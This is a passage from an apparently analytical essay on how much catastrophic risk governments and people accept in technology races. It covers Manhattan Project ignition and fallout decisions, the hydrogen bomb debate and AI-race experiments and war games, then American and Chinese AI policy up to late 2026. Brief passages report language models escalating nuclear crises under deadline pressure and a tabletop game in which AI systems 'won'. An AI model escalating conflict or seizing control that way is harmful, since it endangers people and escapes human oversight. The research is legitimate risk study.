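Bethe rejected the number altogether. He wrote in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and he thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In the 1991 interview he added that Compton had kept worrying because he had never seen Bethe's calculations, let alone Konopinski's better ones. The limit therefore rests only on Buck's report, 14 years after the test, of a conversation with Compton, who may not have known the physics. Hendrycks and colleagues may still be right to recommend the limit as a standard for AI, but probably nobody applied it in 1945.

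If Compton did mean it, the limit is very strict. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the bomb raised the chance of winning the war from 30% to 70%. Expected value would then justify a limit of three in a million only if a Nazi victory would have been more than 99.999% as good as an Allied one. Someone who took a very long view could believe that. If a thousand years of Nazi rule were worth nothing, and everything afterwards went as well as it would have anyway, they would need to expect humanity to last about 133 million more years. More likely, Compton wanted to be practically certain and picked a small number to express that.

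The Manhattan Project's scientists took seriously the danger that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, looked for a physical reason why it could not happen, and found one. People who warn about an AI race often misdescribe this, saying that the scientists thought they might burn up the atmosphere and tested the bomb anyway. The scientists' estimate of the risk was close to zero, so their decision to test is almost no evidence of how much risk they would have tolerated. Enrico Fermi did take bets before the test on whether the air would catch fire, but Bethe says Fermi was joking to relieve the tension.

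The 1942 case sets a high standard for AI developers. Nuclear physicists knew the forces between nuclei well enough to bound the worst case. Nobody can do this yet for loss of control, because no equation gives an upper limit on what a future system could do. A laboratory that followed the 1942 example would wait until it had a similarly strong argument.

Other parts of the story are less reassuring. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater at the first test in July than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited when he saw the flash. Very few people took part in the decision, and Daniel Ellsberg, who later worked on nuclear war planning, found no evidence that the scientists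 had told the civilian leadership about this risk.

Hitler apparently heard about the risk that a nuclear chain reaction could run out of control. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether this could happen and getting no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star.

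### Fallout from the Trinity test

Trinity was certain to spread radioactive material, and about 65,000 people lived in the five counties most at risk. The fallout is therefore a better case than atmospheric ignition for studying tolerated harm. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered and Japan had no serious bomb programme, so the United States was no longer racing anybody to build the weapon. It was still in a hurry because President Truman wanted to tell his allies about the bomb at the upcoming Potsdam Conference. The test went ahead even though the weather was not ideal.

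The scientists expected the danger to the public to be modest if the weather was right. Two physicists had warned in June that radiation might do considerable damage, and one of them, Joseph Hirschfelder, later said that very few people had believed their prediction of fallout. Less than a month before the test, the project's chief medical officer persuaded its military head, General Leslie Groves, to send out monitoring teams, in large part because of fear of lawsuits.

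On the afternoon of the test, one team found that the radiation in Carrizozo, a town 35 miles away, was too strong for its meter to measure. Officers considered evacuating the town, but the cloud soon moved on. In a canyon 20 miles from the explosion, the dose over two weeks was 139 rad, enough to make an unprotected person ill. Exposure in some places exceeded the limits the project had set beforehand, but its staff did not order anyone to leave or take shelter. The army told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up.

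Researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020 that fallout from the Trinity test probably caused several hundred cancers, though their data were poor. Infant deaths in New Mexico rose from 89 per 1,000 births in 1944 to 101 in 1945, then fell to 78 in 1946, but a one-year rise across a whole state can't establish the cause. Congress left the New Mexicans out of the compensation scheme it set up in 1990 for people living downwind of the Nevada tests.

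Some of the risk was underestimated, since most of the staff didn't expect so much fallout. But the project also tolerated risk by ignoring its own exposure limits after the readings came in. A later official history of the laboratory's releases blamed wartime pressure to keep secrets and avoid legal claims, and said officials would probably not have made the same choices in later tests. Groves concluded that nobody should live within 150 miles of any future site.

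The project's leaders were therefore willing to impose a hidden danger on people who hadn't consented, even with no rival close behind. Russell's and Häggström's objections about consent thus apply to a real case. But what is known of the leaders' reaction to Teller's question suggests they would not have accepted a serious chance of killing everyone.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

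A hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to start fusion in forms of hydrogen. It was expected to be about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. People feared a catastrophe from its use in war, whereas the AI debate is mostly about accidents and loss of control.

In September 1945 a panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence advised the government not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Compton explained that they "should prefer defeat in war" to winning through the human disaster that the weapon would cause. Galison and Bernstein found this in a letter he wrote at the time, so it is much better evidence of his views than the 1959 interview.

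By 1947 or 1948, however, Compton was urging the government to make sure the United States got the Super first. Galison and Bernstein attribute the change to growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union. The weapon was still as destructive, but Compton now wanted to build it because he was more afraid of the Soviet Union. In the models, enmity likewise lowers L and raises the danger a person will accept. Compton may also have come to believe that possessing the bomb would prevent anybody from using it.

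Research continued slowly until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Los Alamos had assumed this would not happen before 1952, according to its associate director, John Manley. In October, Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviet Union was giving the Super top priority and might be ahead. They had little evidence. They pointed out that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on light elements, and that a country behind in atomic bombs had every reason to skip to the next weapon.

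Teller wrote that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless". The chemist Harold Urey expected that a Soviet monopoly would bring an ultimatum to surrender. Both were describing a decisive strategic advantage, though neither used the term. McMahon even favoured warning the Soviet Union that the United States might attack if it tried to build the bomb. Katzke and Futerman fear this kind of preventive attack in an AI race.

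The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee what to do. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, with Oppenheimer in the chair, and all eight opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They doubted the design and thought the bomb might be poor value, but they gave it a better than even chance of working within five years. They opposed the effort mainly because of the destruction the bomb would cause.

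Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super whatever the Soviet Union did. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide", and they were alarmed that the fallout from even a few explosions could have global effects. They argued that if the Soviet Union attacked with a hydrogen bomb, America could answer with atomic bombs. They also saw a chance to limit war by setting an example.

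Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate report. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they made renunciation conditional and proposed that the United States invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge would not need inspectors, because nobody could finish such a weapon without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test.

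Galison and Bernstein note that the two groups never argued out their difference. If atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet Super, as the majority claimed, America could safely renounce the weapon for good. Fermi and Rabi implied that America would need a Super once the Soviet Union had one, but they too wrote that atomic bombs would be adequate for retaliation, so it isn't clear why America would need one.

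In December, Lee DuBridge, one of the six, compared the Super with atomic bombs. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful destroys only a hundred times the area. He thought 30 atomic bombs would do the same job against any realistic target. Each Super would use material and reactor time that could produce eight atomic bombs, and there were also development costs. He concluded that the Super would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same resources. If he was right, getting it second would be a disadvantage but would fall far short of surrender.

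The commissioners voted three to two against the Super. Lewis Strauss, one of the minority, tried to convince his colleague Henry Smyth with three written questions. Smyth answered yes to the first two, which asked whether the Soviets could build it and whether they might. The third asked whether America could then risk not having it. Smyth wrote "I don't know", and asked in return whether America could risk the international situation that it was helping to create. Strauss labelled the page an oversimplification.

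The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, told Truman it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the Super if the United States did not. Truman thought their case "made a lot of sense". Secretary of State Dean Acheson had consulted Oppenheimer but was baffled by his view, and asked how anybody could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 a committee of Acheson, the defence secretary and the Commission's chairman recommended going ahead with the Super, and Truman approved after a seven-minute meeting.

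None of the arguments that reached Truman included a numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe, so his decision can't show how much risk he would tolerate. The day after announcing it, he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had been spying for the Soviet Union. On 10 March, partly out of fear that Fuchs had given away something vital, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production before anybody knew whether the bomb could work. This order is slightly more informative, because the government dropped a precaution when its rival suddenly looked closer, but the precaution guarded more against wasting money than against disaster.

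Oppenheimer, Conant and their colleagues moved the opposite way. They had gone along with slow research on the Super since early 1947, and turned against it only after the Soviet test. Bethe refused to join the project in the winter of 1949–50, then agreed to consult after the Korean War began, still hoping that the weapon would prove impossible. In a public opinion poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73% approved of the decision, but about half would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, a share that rose to 68% by March. A close rival apparently makes some people accept more danger and others want an agreement more urgently.

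### If the United States had held back

Soviet physicists proposed a hydrogen bomb in December 1945. *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012) describes their design, known as the "Tube", which resembled Teller's and may have come from espionage. It reports that nobody did further calculations on the Tube before 1949, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb to ignite it. When physicists did the calculations, they found that the energy released only just equalled the energy lost, and their figures were very rough.

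Lawrence and Alvarez were therefore wrong if they imagined a crash programme on this design, but they were right that the Soviet Union would pursue such weapons. In August 1953 it tested a different kind of bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. Teller's original design also had serious problems. Truman had ordered the country to race to build a bomb that, as then conceived, would not work. The successful design came from a new idea that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had in 1951.

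In 1975 Herbert York, a physicist who had run the Livermore laboratory in the 1950s, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have kept improving its ordinary atomic bombs, as the committee wanted.

| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
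|---|---|---|---|
| Largest American bomb by the end of 1952 | 10 megatons (fusion) | 0.5 megatons (fission) | 0.5 megatons (fission) |
| Soviet test of August 1953 | a few hundred kilotons | the same | the same |
| First true Soviet superbomb | November 1955, a few megatons | much later | November 1955 |

The United States tested the half-megaton bomb in November 1952 as a backup, two weeks after its first fusion explosion. York argued that with this bomb, the country would not have been behind in August 1953 even without a Super, because the Soviet test would only have brought the Soviet Union level.

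Even in the worst plausible case, the gap would have been limited. Suppose that the August 1953 test had prompted the United States to start on the Super, and that the work had taken 33 months, as it did after Truman's decision. The first American superbomb would have exploded in May 1956, six months after the Soviet one. In the meantime, by DuBridge's rule, a three-megaton Soviet bomb would have destroyed about 3.3 times the area of the largest American bomb. That would have been a real disadvantage, but the United States would have had plenty of atomic bombs to retaliate with.

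York thought restraint had much less than an even chance of preventing or greatly delaying the superbomb. Success would have meant postponing it until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, both of whom were more interested in arms limits than their predecessors. He argued that this outcome was so valuable that "at least some small risk was clearly worth running". York reversed the break-even argument by asking how much risk of falling behind one should accept to avoid a more dangerous world.

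His case depends partly on hindsight. In January 1950 Truman could not know that the half-megaton bomb would work, or that the Soviet Union would need nearly six years. But Fermi and Rabi, who knew neither fact, had proposed something similar at the time, relying on detecting a Soviet test and on the atomic bombs America already had.

The actual race is also evidence about decisive advantages. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and exploded a true superbomb three years before the Soviet Union did, but it did not dominate any other country as a result. DuBridge had observed in 1949 that the atomic monopoly had not made the Soviets give in to American demands. However, the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and never tried to use its lead for conquest. A more ruthless government with more bombs might have got further. Still, Teller and Urey predicted that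 the side without the Super would be helpless, and the Soviet Union was not helpless during the three years it lacked one.

### Races against a rival who was not racing

The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. German chemists had discovered fission in 1938, and many of the scientists who pressed for an American programme were refugees from Hitler who could imagine what he would do with a monopoly. President Roosevelt approved the effort in October 1941. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a comparable one. Inside Science notes that the reasons were largely logistical. A bomb would have taken three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed its labour and materials for other weapons. Most American spending on the bomb came after that decision.

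The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. In late 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a panel of experts warned President Eisenhower that the United States was falling behind in intercontinental missiles. Air Force and CIA analysts predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds by about 1960. Such a force might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, allowing the Soviets to attack without much fear of retaliation or to use the threat as blackmail. Ellsberg, then at RAND, recalled that he and another young colleague didn't join its generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

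In 1961 Ellsberg learned of a new secret estimate that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site. The United States had about 40. Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American analysts had earlier also overestimated Soviet bomber production, expecting hundreds of one model when the Soviet Union built only 93.

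Some people who worry about AI conclude that fear of falling behind can itself create the race. Without the refugee scientists' fear of Hitler, nuclear weapons might have arrived as much as a decade later, perhaps after Stalin's death, when international control would have had better prospects. Without the fear of a missile gap, the build-up of long-range missiles might have started about five years later. These dates are guesses, but it is plausible that both would have come later.

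The obvious reply is that the people who made these decisions could not have known, and for the atomic bomb this reply is strong. In 1941 nobody in Washington could inspect German laboratories, and a German monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified a large effort. The break-even formula shows why the chance of a race matters. With L = 0.2, the usual 70% and 30% odds, and no risk from the rival's own project, the break-even risk is 42% if the rival is certainly racing. If the rival is not racing, the government can take its time and eventually win safely. The break-even risk therefore falls to 18% when there is a 50% chance that the rival is racing, and to about 3% when there is a 10% chance.

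A physicist in 1942 who saw only a 10% chance that Germany was pursuing a bomb could still justify joining the American programme, as far as accidents went, because the risk of igniting the atmosphere was about zero. A government that expects a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe from AI can't use that justification. It needs much better evidence that its rival is really racing, and should be willing to spend a lot to get it.

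The reply is weaker for the missile gap. Army and Navy analysts disputed the Air Force's figures during the 1950s but had little influence, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking the estimates. The reply also doesn't explain why people carried on after they learned the facts. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign for that reason. The United States kept building missiles after the 1961 estimate. A race can start from ignorance, but by the time the facts come in, laboratories, budgets and careers depend on it.

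Intelligence estimates can also understate a rival's progress. Los Alamos expected the first Soviet atomic bomb three years later than it came. The Soviet Union made the opposite mistake in the 1970s, when it assumed that America was secretly breaking the treaty against biological weapons. It responded by building the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Nixon had already shut down the American one. Listing only imaginary races would make every fear of a rival look foolish, when some rivals really were close.

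### What survival hides

All of these cases left survivors to describe them. A civilisation that takes ten gambles, each with a 10% chance of ending it, has about a 35% chance of surviving them all. If it does, its historians will find ten successes out of ten, just as they would if the gambles had been perfectly safe. Humanity's survival is therefore very weak evidence about how dangerous its past decisions were.

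Other evidence can show whether we survived a danger by luck. Physics rules out igniting the atmosphere, and anybody can redo the calculation, so surviving the Trinity test was not luck. Avoiding war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 looks more like luck, since Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even, and no calculation shows he was wrong. Smaller harms, like the fallout in New Mexico, are easier to judge because they leave people behind to count the damage. They may be the best guide to how a hurried government treats a danger it has noticed.

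Three cases in the record bear on whether people accept more risk as a rival gets closer: Compton's change of mind, Truman's order of March 1950, and the opposite reaction of Oppenheimer's committee. These are too few to estimate a rate, and they are not independent, since the same few dozen Americans appear in most of them. Almost nobody wrote down a probability at the time. The only exact limit anyone remembers, three in a million, appeared in print 14 years later.

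## Experiments and role-play: how people behave when they fall behind

An experiment can show how people choose when they know the exact odds, which the nuclear record cannot. Fernández Domingos and Han ran one as an online game about an AI race.

### A race for a £2 prize

Participants played in pairs, each as a company racing a competitor for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of the game's currency, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.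 The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's chance of a "setback" that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk. Only the winner, or two players who tied, could suffer a setback. Each player saw their own risk, as well as both players' last choices and progress.

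The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% of the time at 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks to influence their choices. Before the race, each participant had picked one of six bets, ranging from a sure 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but the bet they picked did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

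Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. However, 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the lower risk may not be the only reason. The difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for players' backgrounds.

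The payoffs help explain why people took so much risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If the opponent always chooses Safe, a player who does the same will tie and earn 59 units, while a player who chooses Unsafe just once will win and earn 99 units on average, with only a 10% risk of a setback. If the opponent always chooses Unsafe, a player who always chooses Safe will lose and earn 5.4 units, while one who always chooses Unsafe will tie and earn 6.8 units on average, despite a 90% chance of losing everything. Taking some risk raises average earnings in both cases, so players who chose Unsafe weren't necessarily ignoring the odds.

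### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Such exploratory analysis is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because researchers who make enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance.

The strongest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. An opponent's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%. The log-odds coefficients in the two most detailed versions of the analysis are 0.640 (p = 0.001) and 0.607 (p = 0.002).

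But in the preregistered analysis, the coefficient is only 0.282 and narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold (p = 0.057). That analysis accounts for some groups of players being more inclined to choose Unsafe than others, because two risk-takers who happen to meet will often choose Unsafe one after the other even if neither is reacting to the other.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next than those who were ahead. The coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048) if the analysis accounts for each player's first choice and −0.238 (p = 0.113) if it doesn't, so only the first is significant. If −0.296 is correct, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind.

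The pattern is different after other moves. The table uses the coefficients from the version that accounts for first choices.

| Player's last choice | Opponent's last choice | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to repeat it when they were ahead. If falling behind makes people reckless in this game, it seems to do so only when they have just been careful.

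Even that is uncertain, because a player could only fall behind by choosing Unsafe less often than the opponent, so cautious people were often behind and reckless people often ahead. This could hide a real effect of being behind, or create the appearance of one. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results don't isolate cause and effect. A cleaner test would choose at random which player starts two steps behind.

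Trailing players also had little to lose, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback. Someone who stayed behind could choose Unsafe in every round and collect the higher pay without risk. A state that is losing an AI race has no such protection, since its own project could still cause a catastrophe. As with the close rivals in the formal models, any extra risk that trailing players took may reflect the payoffs rather than a greater tolerance for risk.

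To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. At a maximum risk of 10%, the most successful strategy was always to choose Unsafe. At 60%, it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move, and at 90%, it was to start with Safe and then copy. But real players behaved almost the same at 90% as at 60%, and the simulation fitted them best when it included a lot of random behaviour.

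The setting was also very unlike a contest between states. After a setback, the winner lost their own earnings and nobody else was hurt. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and a bonus of at most £5. They did not represent a country, and they couldn't talk to their opponent or negotiate. The experiment is some evidence that people become reckless when their opponent is reckless, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone would risk other people's lives to avoid defeat.

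### Contestants and leaders who are losing

Fernández Domingos and Han note that earlier experiments on contests often found that people take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes nearly everything, though the results depend on the rules and on who is competing. Before each lift, professional weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt, which shows how much risk they mean to take. The economists Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) found that those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far behind took less. The competitors just behind the leaders resemble the "frustrated" laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, which gambles while it still has a chance of winning.

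The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) proposed prospect theory as a more general explanation. They argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have or expect to have, and that losses hurt more than equal gains please. In one of their studies, 80% of people said they preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, even though the gamble loses more on average.

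The theory implies that two governments in an AI race could accept very different risks even with the same odds and the same L. Suppose a government is certain to lose if it holds back and certain to win if it races and avoids a catastrophe. If L = 0.6, racing has the higher expected value as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 40%. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated from choices about money that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and that the size of each gain or loss should be raised to the power 0.88 because people become less sensitive as amounts grow. The table applies these figures to one government that regards second place as normal and another that regards first place as normal.

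| | Second place is normal | First place is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Value of second place | 0 | −1.00 |
| Value of victory | +0.45 | 0 |
| Value of catastrophe | −1.44 | −2.25 |
| Highest risk at which it would race | 24% | 45% |

At a 35% risk, the government used to second place would hold back and the one used to being first would race. Including the theory's adjustment for how people misjudge probabilities moves the two governments' thresholds further apart, to roughly 14% and 49%. Nobody knows whether estimates from gambles over money apply to gambles over humanity's survival, so the direction of the difference matters more than its size.

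In this theory, a government's expectations matter more than its rank. The United States appears to be ahead in AI, but if its leaders regard first place as normal, the prospect of losing it may make them as willing to gamble as the leaders of a country that is already behind. China's leaders might be more cautious if they are used to being second, and less cautious if they think they are recovering a position their country ought to have.

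Political scientists have used prospect theory to explain what leaders do in international crises. Rose McDermott (1998) applies it to President Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in April 1980. Carter was losing support at home and prestige abroad when he approved a mission that his secretary of state opposed as too dangerous. It failed, and eight servicemen died. McDermott's explanation is plausible, but historians usually infer a leader's reference point after they know what he did, and hindsight makes it easy to find a loss behind almost any gamble. Carter may also have thought the mission was likely to work, in which case his estimated risk was low and his tolerated risk need not have risen.

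Leaders may also gamble for selfish reasons. A president who expects to lose office over a failing war may prolong it, because a worse defeat would hurt him little more and a lucky turn might save him. George Downs and David Rocke (1994) call this "gambling for resurrection". In the earlier example with odds of 70% and 30%, a country with L = 0.6 should accept a risk of at most 22%. A leader who cares only about keeping power, and would lose it in either a defeat or a catastrophe, has an L of 0 and would accept up to 59%. The comparison is imperfect because losing an election is much better than dying in an AI catastrophe, so it fits best where a ruler expects to be killed if defeated.

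### *Intelligence Rising*

In role-play exercises, players represent a country and can do more than speed up or slow down. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about the AI race, teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies that develop AI. A game typically has four teams and takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, said they had spent a lot of time trying and failing to make it much shorter, although an abbreviated version takes about three hours. He and his colleagues also built an online version, but find the board game's results more instructive.

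Over four years, the game's facilitators oversaw 43 sessions, almost 200 hours of play. They reported that states behind in the race often started a conflict when a rival was close to deploying very powerful AI, even in games where safety work had gone well.

The detail about safety suggests what the losing teams feared. If the leader's AI was unlikely to cause an accident, a rival that attacked anyway was presumably afraid of the leader's victory. Safety research can reduce the risk of catastrophe while leaving L unchanged, and on this evidence it may not reassure a rival at all. A leader might also have to show convincingly that it would not use its AI to dominate anyone.

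The facilitators' finding is about starting wars, so it supports the claim that laggards may launch preventive attacks more directly than it supports the claim that they will cut corners on AI safety. The two decisions are related, because attacking a nuclear-armed rival also risks disaster to avoid defeat. But a team willing to bomb a data centre could still take great care with its own AI.

The evidence is also informal. The facilitators were describing patterns they had noticed while running the games, and they said "often" rather than giving a rate. Without a comparison between games in which the states were level and similar games in which one was behind, we can't tell how much difference being behind made.

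### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has run a larger series of shorter exercises, in which participants discuss a crisis and recommend what the American president should do. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs in about a year, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders taking part. The runs totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of runs.

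*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that deals directly with the fear of falling behind. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have built AGI and asked for government support.

Players reacted to this news in different ways. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Others, more worried about safety, wanted an understanding with China, even if that meant giving up some of America's advantage. Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

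Everyone in this scenario faced the same Chinese programme and the same deadline, so the gap between the rivals can't explain why some players wanted to race and others wanted to negotiate. Their beliefs about AGI and the danger evidently mattered a great deal. Americans were similarly divided after the Soviet atomic test in 1949.

The measures that players suggested were also fairly mild. They often recommended investment, looser energy regulation, and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Someone can support all of these without accepting a serious chance of catastrophe, especially if they doubt there is one. Predd and colleagues describe what players recommended and how they ranked the two dangers, but we can't infer from a ranking the highest probability of catastrophe a player would have accepted.

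The exercise also ends with advice to the president, so players never faced China's response. This may make aggressive options look less risky than they are. But players also had no opponent who could provoke them, which may be one reason they recommended subsidies rather than war.

### How a game can produce a conflict

*Intelligence Rising* and the online experiment both suggest that people who are behind will do dangerous things to avoid losing. They share some of the same weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than matching results from two very different methods would be. Both are races that somebody can win, and the consequences for the players end with the session. A team that is about to lose therefore has no reason to protect its simulated country, whereas a real government has to live with any war it starts.

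*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which language models played leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, offers some evidence that an approaching deadline encourages escalation. In early versions without an enforced deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually backed down, even when the instructions made its survival depend on acting first. It became more aggressive only under explicit time pressure. Trailing players came back to win eight of the 21 games, sometimes through desperate escalation near a deadline. Language models may not behave like people, but researchers could easily compare how human players behave with and without a deadline.

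Role-players also usually accept the premise that AI could decide the contest, because otherwise there would be little point in playing. Real leaders may not believe it, and Rendall and colleagues think this may make them less likely to start a preventive war over superintelligence. Real leaders would also have to fear nuclear retaliation, which poses no real danger to players in a board game.

Facilitators can influence the result without meaning to. Players in an open-ended exercise try things that the rules don't cover, so facilitators have to decide whether a cyberattack succeeds or how a rival's allies react. If they tend to let bold moves succeed, perhaps because that makes the game more interesting, players will learn to make bold moves. In *Intelligence Rising*, the facilitators also decided which patterns to report.

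The briefing matters at least as much. One participant in a different tabletop exercise played two versions of it. In one, the American government was competent and very worried about AI, and it led an international pause that let humanity win easily. In the other, the Chinese government had those qualities, and it considered American dominance as unacceptable as extinction. The AI systems won that game easily, partly because China had much less leverage. Two games are weak evidence, but the organisers chose in advance which government would be cautious, and that choice probably affected the outcome more than anything the players did.

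Finally, people who volunteer for a role-play of an AI race are unlikely to be typical of those who would govern a real one. Many probably already think that AI is dangerous, that a race is under way, or both. RAND's policymakers are closer to the people who would decide, but they are advising an imaginary president. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, organised a White House simulation of an AI arms race with China in 2022. If so, real officials have taken part in a similar exercise, but the results are classified.

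The online experiment and the role-play exercises also gave players different options when they fell behind. Players in the online race could only choose how fast to go, so a trailing player who preferred a deal could not propose one. RAND's players could recommend an understanding with China, and some did. An experiment that offers only speed or caution may therefore exaggerate how much people want to race.

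RAND could test the effect of falling behind fairly cheaply, since it already runs many of these exercises. It could tell a randomly chosen half of the groups that the United States is six months ahead and the other half that it is six months behind, with the rest of the scenario unchanged. It could then give every player the same estimate of the risk and ask for the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still advise the president to go ahead.

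## Government documents and conduct: whether accepted risk has risen since 2024

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has published an estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, or said how high a chance it would accept. Anyone asking whether that limit has risen since 2024 has to work from policy documents, speeches and decisions.

When a government lets a project go ahead, it shows only that it tolerates at least the risk it sees in that project. Its decisions show that this tolerance has risen only if it first refuses a risk and later accepts one at least as large. Suppose a president halts a project in 2024 because she puts the risk at 5%, and in 2026 lets a similar project go ahead at 10%. Her limit has risen from below 5% to at least 10%. If she had let both projects go ahead, her limit could have been 30% all along.

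Neither government is known to have stopped a frontier AI project because it feared a catastrophe. The codings below are therefore judgments about the most plausible reading of each entry.

| Date | Entry | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The United States repeals safety reporting rules | Lower estimated risk |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Lower estimated risk |
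| December 2025 | The United States approves sales of advanced chips to China | Doubt that a lead in AI is decisive |
| January 2026 | The War Department ranks slowness above "imperfect alignment" | Higher tolerated risk, in military use |
| February 2026 | Anthropic makes pausing depend on its lead | Higher tolerated risk |
| March 2026 | China's Five-Year Plan mentions general AI briefly | No sign of a state race to superintelligence |
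| August–September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | More caution |
| September 2026 | President Trump rejects a slowdown | Lower estimated risk |
| September 2026 | China rejects a slowdown, and a report linked to its internet regulator covers loss of control | Some caution, but not about speed |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | Slightly more caution |
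| November 2026 | Trump announces "joint guardrails" with China | More caution, without details |

### American policy before 2026

Fear of a decisive Chinese lead was already common in Washington under President Biden. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes officials who came to expect that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. A year later it also ordered companies to report on the safety of their most powerful models, so officials then saw no need to choose between staying ahead of China and overseeing safety.

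President Trump rescinded that order soon after he took office in January 2025, as the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. In July his administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state laws on AI and buying more AI for the government, especially the armed forces. It also recommended research on how to control AI systems, and tests of frontier models for national security risks.

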